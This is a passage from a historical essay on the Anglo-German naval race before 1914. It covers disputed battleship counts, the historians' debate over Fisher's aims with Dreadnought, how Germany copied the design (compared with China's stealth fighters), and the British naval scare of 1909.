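|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1905–06 | 4 | 0 | no German ships | no German ships |
| 1906–07 | 7 | 3 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 1907–08 | 10 | 6 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 1908–09 | 12 | 10 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

The military history blog Weapons and Warfare gives the same count of twelve ships to ten for the period after the 1908–09 estimates. The budgets and the German laws agree with this count, though the blog isn't a strong source on its own. The count includes ships that had been ordered but not yet built, so it doesn't describe the fleets that could have fought in 1908, when Britain still had a comfortable superiority at sea.

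The fall from 2.3 to 1.2 in two years alarmed people in Britain, but the table suggests that the new ship caused only part of it. Dreadnought made recent orders matter more than the old fleet, and the British government then ordered eight ships in three years while Germany ordered ten. Had Britain kept to the four a year in the Cawdor memorandum, it would have had sixteen to ten, the ratio Churchill adopted in 1912.

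The savings were reasonable when the government made them. Japan had just destroyed most of the Russian fleet, relations with France were good, and Britain had many pre-dreadnoughts. Even so, Ross notes an outcry in both Houses of Parliament in July 1906 when the Admiralty dropped one battleship from that year's programme. Ministers could build slowly as long as the older ships counted towards Britain's naval strength, but the public was coming to think that only dreadnoughts counted. The Admiralty had encouraged this view by advertising Dreadnought as a ship that made all others obsolete.

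### Why the counts disagree

Skold's figures are the longest series available, but they depend heavily on his counting rule. He took his numbers from *The Statesman's Yearbook*, an annual reference work, and counted as capital ships only those it described as first-rate that year. A ship could therefore drop off the list simply because better ones had appeared. Even his 1898 figure of 39 British ships to 8 German, a ratio of 4.9, is open to argument, because Hurd found only four modern German battleships that year. Using Hurd's number would double the ratio.

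Skold treats every pre-dreadnought as obsolete from 1906. By his count, Britain had modern capital ships in 1907 and 1908 and Germany had none, so the ratio of British to German ships was infinite. His graph shows these years as zero only because the software could not divide by zero. The ratio fell quickly once German dreadnoughts began to enter service, to 2.0 in 1910 and 1.48 in 1914. It averaged 1.66 from 1906 to 1915.

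This sudden jump and fall is to be expected when a new type replaces an old one and only the new type counts. The side that builds the first example has an infinite lead until the other builds one. After that, the ratio moves towards the ratio of what each side has built since the change, regardless of what they owned before. The jump is very little evidence of who would have won a battle in 1907. Britain gained one excellent ship that year and a few more later, but the ratio was infinite because the count excluded the whole existing German battle fleet.

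Skold attributes the high average of 4.1 for 1899 to 1915 largely to the temporary boost from Dreadnought, but his own numbers don't support this. The ratio averaged only 1.66 over the last ten of those seventeen years, so it must have averaged about 7 or more in the seven years before 1906. Something else raised it in those years, most likely an earlier change of the same kind. Skold mentions that many ships changed rank after 1898, when Tirpitz started to build more advanced battleships. Germany's old ships would have dropped off the list before its new ones were ready to replace them.

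Counts of British and German capital ships in the summer of 1914 differ mainly because they include different ships. History of War's *German Battleship Classes of the First World War* gives 20 British dreadnoughts and 13 German ones completed when the war began. Abbatiello also counts battlecruisers and gets 29 and 17, which implies that Britain had nine battlecruisers and Germany four. Bönker's totals of 45 and 26 also include ships under construction, which adds sixteen British ships and nine German ones.

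Skold does not print his totals for 1914, but he says the British fleet was 147.6 per cent of the German, which matches 31 ships to 21. He has two more British ships and four more German ones than Abbatiello, perhaps because the yearbook listed some that were close to completion or classified a few borderline ships differently.

| Ships counted in 1914 | Britain | Germany | British ships per German ship |
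|---|---|---|---|
| First-rate capital ships, by Skold's rule | 31 | 21 | 1.48 |
| Completed dreadnought battleships | 20 | 13 | 1.54 |
| Completed dreadnought battleships and battlecruisers | 29 | 17 | 1.71 |
| Dreadnoughts and battlecruisers, completed or under construction | 45 | 26 | 1.73 |

The differences between these ratios are small, but they matter because the two governments' targets were also close together. Tirpitz wanted Britain to have no more than 1.5 ships for each German one, and Churchill wanted at least 1.6. By Skold's count, Tirpitz had just reached his target and Churchill had missed his. The counts that include battlecruisers reverse both results. If only completed battleships are counted, both men narrowly missed their targets.

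The ships that matter for a battle in August 1914 are the completed ones, including battlecruisers, which both navies meant to use in a fleet action. Counting these gives a British-to-German ratio of 1.71. The ships under construction are better evidence of how the race was going, and there is no sign in them that Germany was about to catch up. Skold's figure deserves less weight than the others because it depends on how a yearbook labelled ships.

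Including older ships should increase Britain's lead, but the figures are unreliable. Skold's count of all large fighting ships, from battleships down to second-class cruisers, puts Britain at 1.75 times the German strength in 1913. Elsewhere he puts the German total at 44 per cent of the British in 1914, which implies a ratio of about 2.3. Such a large change in one year is hard to believe. He warns that ships kept moving between categories in his source, and he calls the series a best guess.

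By these counts, Germany narrowed the gap from about five to one in 1898 to about 1.7 to one in 1914. Most of this was due to Tirpitz's building programme. Germany was steadily enlarging its fleet under the law of 1900, so the gap would have narrowed even without Dreadnought as the older British ships wore out.

### What Fisher wanted

Dreadnought reduced the value of Britain's existing fleet, which Germany could not match. That made the ship an odd choice if Fisher built it to beat the German navy, and historians have argued since the 1980s about whether he was thinking of Germany at all.

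The older view, which Ross summarises in his survey of the debate, comes from Arthur Marder's history of the navy under Fisher, published from 1961. Marder held that the Admiralty already saw Germany as the main enemy when Fisher took over in 1904, and that Fisher rebuilt the navy to contain the German fleet. In his account, Dreadnought was central to this because it combined speed with firepower and British yards could build such ships faster and more cheaply than anyone else's.

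Revisionist historians begin with Britain's finances. Jon Sumida argued in 1989 that Britain could no longer afford all its kinds of warship, and that Fisher got his post by promising to do more with less. Lord Selborne, the minister who appointed him, told the admirals to start from a gold sovereign and ask "How much can we squeeze out of it", rather than draw up ideal plans and then look for the funds.

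France had large, fast armoured cruisers designed to attack British merchant ships on the oceans, and British cruisers stationed overseas were too weak to fight them and too slow to escape. Charles Fairbanks (1991) and Nicholas Lambert (1999) argue that Fisher hoped to use the money to build battlecruisers that could hurry to wherever they were needed. Submarines and torpedo boats would protect Britain itself by making the narrow seas too dangerous for an invader, which Lambert calls flotilla defence. This plan would have left very little for battleships to do, and Fairbanks even treats Dreadnought as a by-product of a failed battlecruiser revolution.

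Good evidence suggests that Fisher thought along these lines. In May 1904 he said that battleships "as we have hitherto known them" were of no use. The 1905–06 budget provided for four armoured cruisers, later reduced to three, and only one battleship. That is hard to explain if his main purpose was to outbuild the German battle fleet.

Fisher's hurry to complete Dreadnought is also hard to explain, because he thought battleships were obsolete. Ross suggests Fisher saw the ship as an intermediate step. Turbines and a uniform armament would convince more doubters if they worked in a battleship, and neither politicians nor the public were ready to give battleships up. Fisher could also control the work at Portsmouth, a naval dockyard he had once run, while the Invincible design came from a private company, Armstrong Whitworth. Ross admits he inferred much of this from Fisher's situation and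 character.

If that was the plan, it went wrong because Dreadnought was finished too quickly. The first of the Invincibles was not ready for trials until the autumn of 1908, two years after Dreadnought. In the meantime the Admiralty had to order more ships, and the only new one it could inspect was the battleship Fisher had been praising. A committee he had set up advised that the armoured ships in the 1906–07 programme should all be battleships of the Dreadnought type. Its members argued that Britain needed few additional big cruisers now that the Russian navy was beaten, and that Germany, the one likely opponent left, was building battleships.

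Seligmann has led the defence of the older view. He questions what danger France and Russia posed after 1905, when the Russian fleet had been sunk. He also points out that Britain had ordered 32 dreadnought battleships by August 1914 and kept them in the North Sea facing Germany. A navy that planned to rely on battlecruisers and torpedo boats would have spent its money differently.

*Naval History by Conspiracy Theory* criticises the way the revisionists use documents. The British war plans of 1907 and 1908 used battleships to meet the German fleet and did not include flotilla defence. Lambert dismissed the 1907 plans as a smokescreen, written to answer Fisher's critics, and argued that the navy put its real plan on paper only in 1912. But George Ballard, who oversaw the 1907 plans and was the navy's most experienced war planner, defended them as serious work. The plan of 1909 followed the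 same lines. It was typed and went only to the commanders who needed it, so it could hardly have been propaganda. The Admiralty's own copy was pulped in 1959, and the plan is known today because Fisher's assistant kept one.

The revisionists have also argued that some of the evidence for their case was destroyed. This is plausible on its face, since only about 2 per cent of the Admiralty's registered files survive. Seligmann answers that the registers still exist and list the titles of the missing files, so a file on a lost secret policy should appear there. Seligmann also sees a lack of evidence for Sumida's theory that the navy secretly planned before 1914 to fight at medium range. Nobody has produced a document describing the plan, and the surviving battle orders call for opening fire at long range.

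Seligmann has the stronger case about the years after 1906. The evidence suggests that Fisher had not handed the defence of the North Sea to torpedo boats. In December 1906 the Admiralty described a new Home Fleet, based near the mouth of the Thames, whose best ships could deal with the whole German navy on their own. In 1909 the director of naval intelligence complained that Fisher could "only think of war as an affair of big fleets".

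But most of this evidence comes from after the ship was designed. Fisher and his committees settled on Dreadnought in 1904 and early 1905, when the Russian fleet still existed and the agreement with France was new and untested. For those months, the budget of one battleship and four cruisers supports the revisionists at least as well as it supports Marder. Bönker argues that Germany became the chief influence on British building only well after 1906, which also fits a change of purpose better than a single plan held throughout.

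On that reading, Fisher was probably not considering how the new ship would affect the battleship balance with Germany, because when he chose the design he was more concerned with French cruisers and the cost of the fleet. By the time Germany had become the main concern, Dreadnought was at sea and other countries were preparing to copy it.

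## How Germany learned to build the new ships

Germany commissioned its first dreadnought, Nassau, in October 1909, two years and ten months after Dreadnought joined the Royal Navy. Germany had bought most of its warships from Britain until 1876. In 1906 its yards had little more than ten years' experience of building modern battleships, and their ships were still clearly worse than British ones. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, *International Security*, 2019) treats Germany's quick catch-up as a sign of how easily an industrial country could once copy the best weapon of the day. The article compares the German case with China's attempt to match American stealth fighters, which are shaped and coated to be hard to detect by radar.

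A battleship combined armour, guns, engines and aiming equipment. Germany was ahead of Britain in some of these and well behind in others.

### Armour, guns and engines

Krupp, the steel and arms firm in Essen, made some of the best armour in the world. According to Gilli and Gilli, six inches of Krupp plate gave about as much protection as eight inches of plate made in Britain by the Harvey process, at three-quarters of the weight. This comparison slightly overstates Germany's advantage, because the Harvey process was older and British makers had already learned from Germany by licensing Krupp's process before 1900.

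Krupp also made the navy's guns. The four ships of the Nassau class had 11.1-inch guns instead of Dreadnought's 12-inch ones, partly because Tirpitz liked smaller guns that fired light shells at high speed. Light shells lose speed sooner than heavy ones, so they suit short ranges. When the navy moved to 12-inch guns, in the Helgoland class of 1911, Krupp made them without great difficulty. The German chemical industry supplied better propellant, and according to some accounts the German naval guns of 1914 were the most advanced anywhere.

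Engines were the weak point. In a steam turbine, steam turns a bladed shaft directly instead of pushing pistons up and down. The British engineer Charles Parsons invented his version in 1884 and patented it, but he sold turbines and licences to foreigners as well. Tirpitz at first discouraged German research on turbines. Once he saw that German industry was falling behind, he got a British company to open a turbine works in Germany, though he did little to ensure that German firms learned from it. They still caught up, and by 1910 or 1911 even firms with no foreign partner were building modern turbines. Gilli and Gilli report that some of these were better than the British ones.

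This came too late for Nassau, which had piston engines. According to World War 1 Naval Combat's *Blucher Class Armoured Cruiser*, the engines took up so much room in the early German dreadnoughts that designers had to arrange the turrets in a hexagon, with two on each side of the ship. Nassau therefore carried twelve heavy guns but could fire only eight to either side. Dreadnought could also fire eight to either side but carried only ten, so Germany had paid for an extra turret that added nothing to the broadside.

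The table gives the German delay for each of the main features, measured from the dates when the ships entered service.

| Feature | First British ship | First German ship | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship with heavy guns of a single calibre | Dreadnought, December 1906 | Nassau, October 1909 | 2 years 10 months |
| The same, with 12-inch guns | Dreadnought, December 1906 | Helgoland class, summer 1911 | about 4½ years |
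| The same, with turbines | Dreadnought, December 1906 | Kaiser, August 1912 | 5 years 8 months |
| Battlecruiser with turbines | Invincible class, 1908 | Von der Tann, September 1910 | about 2 years |

Gilli and Gilli say that Germany needed three to five years to copy Dreadnought. That is about right, though five and a half is fairer if the copy must have turbines. The longer delays must partly reflect cost and caution rather than engineering ability, because Von der Tann had turbines almost two years before any German battleship did.

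### Aiming the guns

To hit a moving ship at long range, gunners need to know its distance and how quickly that distance is changing. Navies called the equipment for this "fire control." A British device, the Dumaresq, calculated the rate of change from the two ships' courses and speeds. Its German counterpart, adopted in 1897, was much clumsier, and until 1910 the German navy designed its fire-control system for battles at only about 6,000 yards.

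Secrecy worked better for fire control than for the rest of the ship. Anyone on the quay at Portsmouth could count Dreadnought's turrets, but the calculating instruments were inside. For some years the Admiralty also paid Arthur Pollen, the inventor who had interested Fisher in long-range gunnery, to keep his system from foreign navies. In 1913 it finally chose a rival system by the naval officer Frederic Dreyer.

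But a British company was still willing to sell the Germans very good equipment. Around 1907 the German navy bought a British rangefinder, then considered the best available, to compare with a new device of its own. Gilli and Gilli report that the two performed about equally well. They also cite a comparison from early 1915 in which German equipment was as accurate at 20,000 yards as the standard British rangefinders were at 15,000 or 16,000.

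They also cite the Battle of Jutland in 1916, giving hit rates of 2.45 per cent for the British and 2.3 per cent for the Germans. Other counts of the hits favour the Germans. German shooting began very well and got worse, while British shooting improved, which they attribute to better British drill and experience. The light also changed during the battle, helping the Germans at first and the British later, so the hit rates are weak evidence of how good the instruments were. Still, such close hit rates would be surprising if German fire control had been years behind.

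### What spying contributed

The German navy had known about the idea of a battleship armed only with big guns since 1903, when Cuniberti published his proposal. German yards also had access to a design for such a ship, but they kept developing older types until late 1905. Gilli and Gilli argue that the navy systematically ignored the intelligence it received about Dreadnought. Tirpitz had a reason to ignore it, because better ships cost more and he was afraid of losing his majority in the Reichstag. Wilhelm's constant interference in ship design caused further delay.

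The most useful thing Germany could learn was that a large ship with turbines and a single calibre of heavy gun worked, and Britain showed the whole world this by building one. Krupp and the German yards then supplied most of the rest from what they already knew, so more spying would not have helped much.

The best-known spy trials of these years had little to do with copying ships. In 1910 a German court convicted two British officers, Brandon and Trench, who had been inspecting coastal defences. In January 1913 a British court convicted George Parrott, a naval gunner, of passing secrets to a German agent, but by then Germany already had turbine battleships at sea. The dates of the German ships can be explained without espionage, though successful spies leave fewer records than those who are caught, and stolen gunnery papers may have helped somewhat.

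### The Blücher story

Popular histories credit British secrecy with one clear success, which was leading Germany to build an outgunned ship. In the usual version, given in WW2 Weapons' *Armoured Cruiser Blücher*, Britain built the Invincibles in great secrecy and deliberately misled the Germans by calling them armoured cruisers. Germany, in this account, replied with Blücher, a large armoured cruiser with twelve 8.2-inch guns, and then discovered that each Invincible had eight 12-inch guns.

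Accounts disagree about when the Germans learned of the new British ships. A page from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi says they found out within a week of Blücher's final approval. The warship reference site Navypedia says they knew by August 1906 but had gone too far to change the design. The Reichstag had voted the money in May, Wilhelm had signed the building order in June, and work began in February 1907. Other accounts say the Germans learned the details of the British guns only around the start of construction.

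The Germans had settled on the guns well before any of these dates. The naval historian Aidan Dodson has traced Blücher's design back to early 1905, and one of the first two sketches already had twelve 8.2-inch guns in six turrets. The Germans knew nothing then of Fisher's plans, which he and his committee had only just agreed. They were responding to the latest British armoured cruisers they knew of, which had 9.2-inch guns, and they guessed that the next ones would carry six or eight. They considered a 9.4-inch gun but rejected it as too big and expensive. The following winter they turned down several more designs because of the cost.

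British deception therefore cannot have been the origin of Blücher's armament. But Britain did keep the Invincibles' guns secret until Germany had committed itself to an older type of ship, and German thrift made a change of plan less likely. The German navy, for its part, called Blücher an "armoured cruiser" in the hope of hiding how powerful the ship was.

Blücher entered service in October 1909, after the British Invincibles it was supposed to match. Its shells weighed 108 kilograms, against about 386 for theirs, but it was better armoured and its guns had a similar effective range. History of War's *SMS Blücher* describes it as in many ways a more logical development of the armoured cruiser than the Invincibles. Blücher cost 28.5 million marks, or roughly £1.4 million, against £1.7 million for an Invincible.

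The British did not count Blücher as a dreadnought. In November 1909, the MP Carlyon Bellairs asked whether the official statistics had always left the ship out because it had only 8-inch guns, and Reginald McKenna, the First Lord, confirmed that the published figures for its armament were correct (Hansard, 1909). Without Blücher, Germany had ordered nine capital ships by 1908–09 instead of ten, and the British lead rises from 1.2 ships for each German one to 1.3.

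In January 1915 British battlecruisers chased a German squadron near the Dogger Bank in the North Sea. They hit Blücher and slowed it down, the German admiral left it behind to save his battlecruisers, and at least 747 men died when it sank. The misjudgment behind Blücher affected only one ship, and the next German large cruiser, Von der Tann, had 11-inch guns and turbines.

### Why copying may have become harder

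Economists have long argued that a country which industrialises late can adopt what others have worked out and avoid their mistakes. Alexander Gerschenkron called this the advantage of backwardness. Gilli and Gilli think it applies to weapons only if the copying country's industry can use foreign knowledge and that knowledge spreads easily between countries. They believe both conditions were true of Germany in 1906 and are much less true of any country now.

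An industry's ability to use outside knowledge is called its absorptive capacity. It depends on laboratories, test ranges, machine tools, skilled workers and experience from earlier projects. Before 1914 a country could get much of this from civilian industry. The machine tools and skills used to make sewing machines and bicycles were also good for making cars, and during the First World War Rolls-Royce delivered a reliable aircraft engine within a year of entering the business. Germany had excellent steelmakers and chemists, and it could put them to work on warships.

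Modern weapons need more specialised equipment, so a country without the right tools may be unable to use even a stolen design. In the Cold War, the Soviet Union learned from the Walker spy ring how the Americans made quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them.

Gilli and Gilli attribute the change mainly to complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 by the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 had 5.6 million. More parts mean more ways for two parts to interfere with each other, so a copier who has all the right parts still has to make them work together. If an aircraft has n parts, the number of possible pairs is n(n − 1)/2, so 300 parts make about 45,000 pairs and 300,000 parts make about 45 billion. Most pairs never affect each other, so this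 exaggerates the problem, but it shows why a thousand times as many parts can cause far more than a thousand times as much trouble.

Complexity also changes the kind of knowledge engineers need. Some of it is tacit, meaning they learn it through practice and cannot fully write it down. In the 1990s the United States set out to refurbish some of its nuclear warheads and found it could no longer make one of the materials, code-named Fogbank. There were few records, and most of the people who had made it in the 1980s had retired or left. Making it again took at least ten years. Gilli and Gilli put the cost at more than $90 million in their journal article and at $69 million in The Washington Post's *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (2019). A foreign spy would have had even less to go on than the Americans, who had made the material before.

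China should have had an easier time than Germany. Its economy grew by about 3,000 per cent between 1991 and 2017, while Germany's grew by 88 per cent between 1890 and 1916. Chinese hackers broke into Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and gained access to about 50 terabytes of data, including designs for American stealth fighters. China also obtained the wreck of an American F-117 stealth aircraft that came down in Serbia in 1999, and it bought engines and technical help from abroad for years.

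China's stealth fighter, the J-20, nevertheless took about twenty years to develop and entered service in 2017, twelve years after the American F-22. Gilli and Gilli judge it inferior in several ways. Its sides and rear are easier to detect, its flight software had problems, and it flew with Russian or older Chinese engines because the engine China wanted, one of which had exploded in a ground test in 2015, was not ready. They say that copying saved China only 14 to 20 per cent of the cost of each aircraft. They quote estimates by Gabe Collins and Andrew Erickson of $100–120 million for a J-20 and about $143 million for an F-22. Those prices would give a saving of 16 to 30 per cent, but both are too uncertain to support much of an argument.

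Mauro Gilli told the journalist Gady that it is still better to have stolen designs than not to have them. But they may be out of date, leave out how to produce a material, or contain instructions that make no sense to anyone who wasn't there. He and Andrea Gilli wrote in The Washington Post that stolen information helps most when a country is "almost there" and has only one or two problems left to solve, which describes Germany in 1906 well.

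### Critics, and the Chinese fighters since

In *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), Robert Farley, who writes on military technology, objected to the choice of cases. He argued that Dreadnought mostly combined existing technologies in a new way, whereas stealth required frontier research. He thought precision-guided weapons were a better modern equivalent of the dreadnought, and China seemed to have mastered those more easily than stealth. He also thought that the spread of some weapons, probably including dreadnoughts, depends less on whether a country can make them than on whether it chooses to pay for them.

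Gilli and Gilli answered in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that they were explaining a change over 150 years, which matters more than differences between kinds of invention. They pointed out that Dreadnought's turbines and fire control were very new, and that the F-22 had also improved on existing stealth aircraft and engines. These points about the two machines are fair, but with one case from each period, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the period and how much from the choice of weapon. Comparing dreadnoughts with missiles might have given quite a different result.

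Farley's other complaint was that they said little about export controls, patents and the legal arms trade. The Soviet propellers are a good example of why these matter. To make them, the Soviet Union needed both the secret and milling machines, which it lacked. In the early 1980s it bought the machines from the Japanese company Toshiba, with control equipment from Kongsberg in Norway, in breach of Western export rules.

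There is also a problem with how they measure success. They say that imitation is worthwhile when it is cheaper and faster than invention. Britain took about two years to go from choosing Dreadnought's design to having the ship. Germany took about four, counting from late 1905, when its yards gave up the older designs. The F-22 and the J-20 each took about twenty. So China took about as long as the country it was copying, while Germany took about twice as long. This doesn't show that copying has become easier, because Britain had rushed its ship and Germany was short of money. But it does suggest that their findings partly reflect how much longer all advanced weapons now take to develop, whether invented or copied.

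They made their stronger argument, about quality, in a second reply in The Diplomat, which explained that a stealth aircraft can lose much of its advantage through a tiny flaw, such as a few slightly loose fasteners. Battleships could tolerate larger flaws. Nassau had the wrong engines and a badly placed pair of turrets, but any British admiral still had to take it seriously. Germany could therefore gain a lot from an imperfect copy.

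China has done better since 2019 than their article might have led readers to expect. J-20s flew with Chinese engines at the 2021 Zhuhai air show, whereas most of those on display three years earlier had used Russian ones. National Security Journal's *I Have Studied Fighter Jets for 3 Decades* puts the number in service at around 250, more than the 194 F-22s in the American programme, but reports specialists' complaints about exposed rivets and poor workmanship. Another article on the same commentary site warns Americans not to treat the aircraft as a flawed imitation. Training material from the Royal Australian Air Force cites two newer Chinese aircraft programmes and concludes that China now leads instead of following.

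The J-20 and the F-22 have never fought, so this evidence can't settle how one would do against the other. It weakens the article's forecast more than its explanation. Without claiming that China was bound to fail, Gilli and Gilli argued that it would have to build up its own industry and go through its own long period of trial and error. China appears to have been doing that.

### Having a design and being able to use it

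A design was of little use without the means to build it quickly. Cuniberti was Italian, but Italy did not have a dreadnought in service until January 1913, more than three years after Germany. Brazil could not build dreadnoughts itself, but it had one by January 1910, almost as soon as Germany, because it ordered the ship from a British yard.

Japan learned from the warships it bought abroad. In 1905, most of its fleet was British-made. It later ordered the battlecruiser Kongo from Vickers in Barrow and had Japanese yards build three more to the same basic design. By the 1920s, according to Gilli and Gilli, Japan could build warships as good as anyone's. Buying a ship with its plans and training gave Japan much more than a stolen drawing would have.

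The political scientist Michael Horowitz, in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), explains the spread of new weapons by their cost and by how much an armed force has to reorganise to use them. He thinks copying the equipment itself is often the easy part. Gilli and Gilli believe nearly the opposite about modern fighters, and the two sides argued about it in *Correspondence* (2019), published in International Security. American air force researchers have recently made a point similar to Horowitz's about stealth. They think Chinese analysts pay too much attention to the technology and too little to the tactics and supporting forces that make it effective, according to Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026).

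Germany had the yards and skills to build dreadnoughts, and it trained its crews well. But it didn't have enough money to build them at the British rate while also paying for an army that might have to fight France and Russia. Gilli and Gilli cite historians who consider the German ships of 1914 better suited to fighting in the North Sea than Britain's, but Britain had many more ships.

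## The scare of 1909: Britain misjudges German building

In the winter of 1908–09 the British Admiralty came to believe that Germany was building dreadnoughts ahead of its published timetable and might soon have as many as Britain. The navy law of 1908 had raised the German rate to four capital ships a year, and Britain had ordered only two that year. After a quarrel in the Cabinet and a public outcry, the government ordered eight ships in a single year. Ministers had told Parliament that Germany was certain to have 13 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, and the leader of the opposition thought 21 was possible, but Germany had only ten by then.

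### German yards and the Krupp works

Britain's habit of letting rivals move first and then overtaking them worked only while its shipyards and gun factories stayed ahead, so naval intelligence watched Germany's closely. According to Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, the navy got only £500 a year for secret work, and Britain had no secret service until the end of 1909. Most of the information came from the naval attaché in Berlin, who toured the German yards openly.

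In 1905 the attaché, Captain Allenby, thought four private yards could deliver ten battleships within five years. Dreadnought made his estimate out of date, because many of the slips he had seen were too small for such a ship. His successor, Commander Philip Dumas, toured the yards again in the summer of 1906 and concluded that Germany could build nine of the largest battleships and three large armoured cruisers in two years and nine months. If speed mattered more than numbers, it could build six battleships in two years.

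These reports caused little alarm at first, because a battleship's heavy guns and their mountings (the machinery that carried and turned them) took longer to make than its hull. Germany bought most of its heavy guns from Krupp, which spent more than 28 million marks between 1903 and 1908 on enlarging its works at Essen. Dumas visited the works twice, and in August 1907 he reported two new workshops of 22,000 square metres each, under construction solely for German navy and Prussian orders.

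H. H. Mulliner, who managed the Coventry Ordnance Works, had sent the Admiralty similar news in May 1906. He later told the newspapers about his warnings, and for many years people saw him as the main source of the scare. His firm made guns and would profit from a larger navy, and a senior officer noted on his letter that someone "unprejudiced" should confirm it. According to Seligmann, the Admiralty already knew about the expansion and learned little from him.

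In July 1908 Captain Slade, the director of naval intelligence, put these reports together and thought that once Krupp's new plant was running, Germany could lay down eight or nine battleships a year and finish each in two and a half to three years. Two months earlier the Admiralty had put Britain's maximum at six a year, each ready two years after the order. But a larger gun factory did not prove that Germany meant to build more ships than the law allowed. McKenna, the First Lord, later told the Commons that Krupp had to expand a good deal just to supply the 1908 programme (Hansard, *House Of Commons*, 1909).

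### Two ships ordered early

In late July 1908, foreign attachés in Berlin heard rumours that Germany would start some of its 1909 ships early. Dumas, who was about to leave his post, later said he had told Fisher in the first week of August. By his account, the Germans were bringing forward two ships almost entirely to keep shipyard workers employed during a slump. Fisher wrote to McKenna on 14 August that the Germans might start an extra dreadnought because their yards were short of work. The Admiralty therefore had a harmless explanation for the early orders before it had good evidence that they had been placed.

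That evidence came in October, when the *Berliner Tageblatt* reported that two battleships not due to be ordered until April 1909 had already been assigned to shipyards. Captain Heath, the new attaché, confirmed the story. By early November he was talking about three ships, and in March the prime minister, Herbert Asquith, told the Commons about four. Tirpitz later admitted to two, and an internal Admiralty report of April 1909 also mentioned only two.

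The Schichau yard in Danzig, which had one of the early orders, refused to let Heath in. The Admiralty then turned to Sir Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who ran the gun and shipbuilding business at Vickers. In late February 1909 he visited Blohm und Voss in Hamburg, where he saw no extra warship on the slips but found the plating shop busier than the yard's known orders could explain. Schichau turned him away too, so he looked in from the frozen water in front of the yard. He saw that the yard had launched a small cruiser early and had begun the keel of a large battleship on the empty slip, more than a month before the contract was due.

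Other reports were harder to interpret. An Argentine naval commission that had toured German factories told the Admiralty that Krupp had about a hundred large naval guns nearly finished. This was less alarming than it sounded. A German battleship carried twelve heavy guns, so a hundred would arm about eight ships, and the published programme already had nine under way. The Admiralty trusted Dawson far more than Mulliner, although Vickers stood to gain from new orders just as the Coventry works did. In this case the trust seems justified, since Tirpitz soon confirmed the early Schichau contract.

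### Four ships, six or eight

In the Cabinet, Chancellor of the Exchequer David Lloyd George and Churchill held out for only four ships. McKenna wanted six, and later eight. Lloyd George dismissed the reports from Germany as "contractors' gossip". On 15 January 1909 the Sea Lords, the admirals on the Admiralty's governing board, signed a statement that the German acceleration was real, and they let it be known that they would all resign if the government ignored them.

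Many historians have agreed with Lloyd George that the evidence was thin. Nicholas Lambert, one of the revisionists on Fisher, has suggested more generally that the Admiralty exploited the public's fear of Germany to get money. Seligmann replies that the people making the case believed it. McKenna had been strict about spending at the Treasury, and Asquith had sent him to the Admiralty largely to keep its spending down, so changing his mind put his career at risk. Sir Alfred Winsloe, the Fourth Sea Lord, gave the same alarming figures in a private letter to another officer, whom he had no reason to mislead. In January 1913, long after the scare could have helped the Admiralty get money, one of its confidential handbooks still described the two ships as ordered early.

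Fisher is harder to judge because he often said whatever suited the moment, so Seligmann relies on what he did. For years Fisher had accepted cuts to the building programme, but in 1909 he fought hard against them and so lost allies in the Cabinet when he badly needed them.

This is good evidence that most of the Admiralty was sincere, but weaker evidence that it examined its information carefully, since officers who already distrusted Germany and wanted more ships had little reason to look for an innocent explanation. Seligmann considers this possibility but thinks they were more likely being prudent.

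The Cabinet agreed on a compromise that let both sides claim they had won. The government would pay for four ships in the usual way, two begun in July 1909 and two in November. It would also ask Parliament for the power to order guns, mountings and armour for four more ships, which could be laid down on 1 April 1910 if Germany kept accelerating. Ordering the parts that took longest to make first would let the Admiralty have all eight ships by March 1912. McKenna told the Commons on 29 March that he did not need to order anything for the second four before July, so the government had about three months to find out more.

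### The forecasts of March 1909

McKenna presented the programme on 16 March, in the debate printed in Hansard's *House of Commons* (1909). He said that two years earlier Germany had hardly any slips large enough for a dreadnought, but that it now had 14, with three more under construction. He added that German firms could make the guns and armour for eight battleships in a year. Asquith admitted that he had unintentionally misled the House a year earlier, when he said that Britain could build a dreadnought in 24 months and Germany needed 30. He now believed that this advantage had gone.

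Arthur Balfour, the leader of the opposition and a former prime minister, replied that ministers were still too optimistic. He assumed that both countries took two years to build a dreadnought and that Germany had begun eight in 1908, the four planned for that year and the four planned for 1909. On that basis, Germany would have 13 dreadnoughts in December 1910 to Britain's ten. If Germany began another eight in 1909, it would have 21 by April 1912, or 25 if it also laid down four more on 1 April 1910. Asquith answered that the German government had said it did not intend to speed up its building, and that he believed it.

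The table compares the forecasts for about 1 April 1912. The British figures assume that yards delivered on time, and any British figure of 20 includes the four extra ships. The German government's figure comes from a question to Grey that August, in Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1909). The last line gives Seligmann's count for spring 1912.

| Forecast | German dreadnoughts | British dreadnoughts |
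|---|---|---|
| Ministers, "certain" | 13 | 16 |
| Ministers, possible | 17 | 20 |
| Balfour, if Germany began eight ships in 1909 | 21 | 20 |
| Balfour, if it also began four on 1 April 1910 | 25 | 20 |
| German government | fewer than 13 until the end of 1912 | no forecast |
| Actual German number | 10 | |

Only the German government's figure was right. Even the number that British ministers called certain was wrong, and Balfour's lower figure of 21 ships was more than twice the true number. According to Seligmann, Germany did not have 21 until after the war had begun.

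Few people at the time could have followed the arithmetic. The Spectator (1909) called the government's calculations "so confused and so tentative" that it declined to go into them. Nevertheless, United Press Association's *NAVAL RIVALRY*, a cable to New Zealand newspapers, reported that the debate had shaken most of the Labour Party and most of the MPs campaigning for smaller armaments, who had meant to vote against the increase. Outside Parliament, people who wanted the full programme without delay took up the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait."

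These forecasts also left out the older ships. On 29 March McKenna confirmed that Britain expected to have 40 efficient pre-dreadnoughts in 1912. One Liberal MP called it monstrous to suppose they were useless, and asked why the navy kept them if they were. McKenna, who did not claim they were useless, compared the Admiralty to a manufacturer whose machines still worked but had lost value because better ones were on sale. He also said Britain could not afford to man both the whole existing fleet and twelve new dreadnoughts, so about as many large ships would have to leave service as joined it. This was a reasonable argument for building dreadnoughts over the long run, but it did not show that Britain would be in danger in 1912.

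### Where the estimates went wrong

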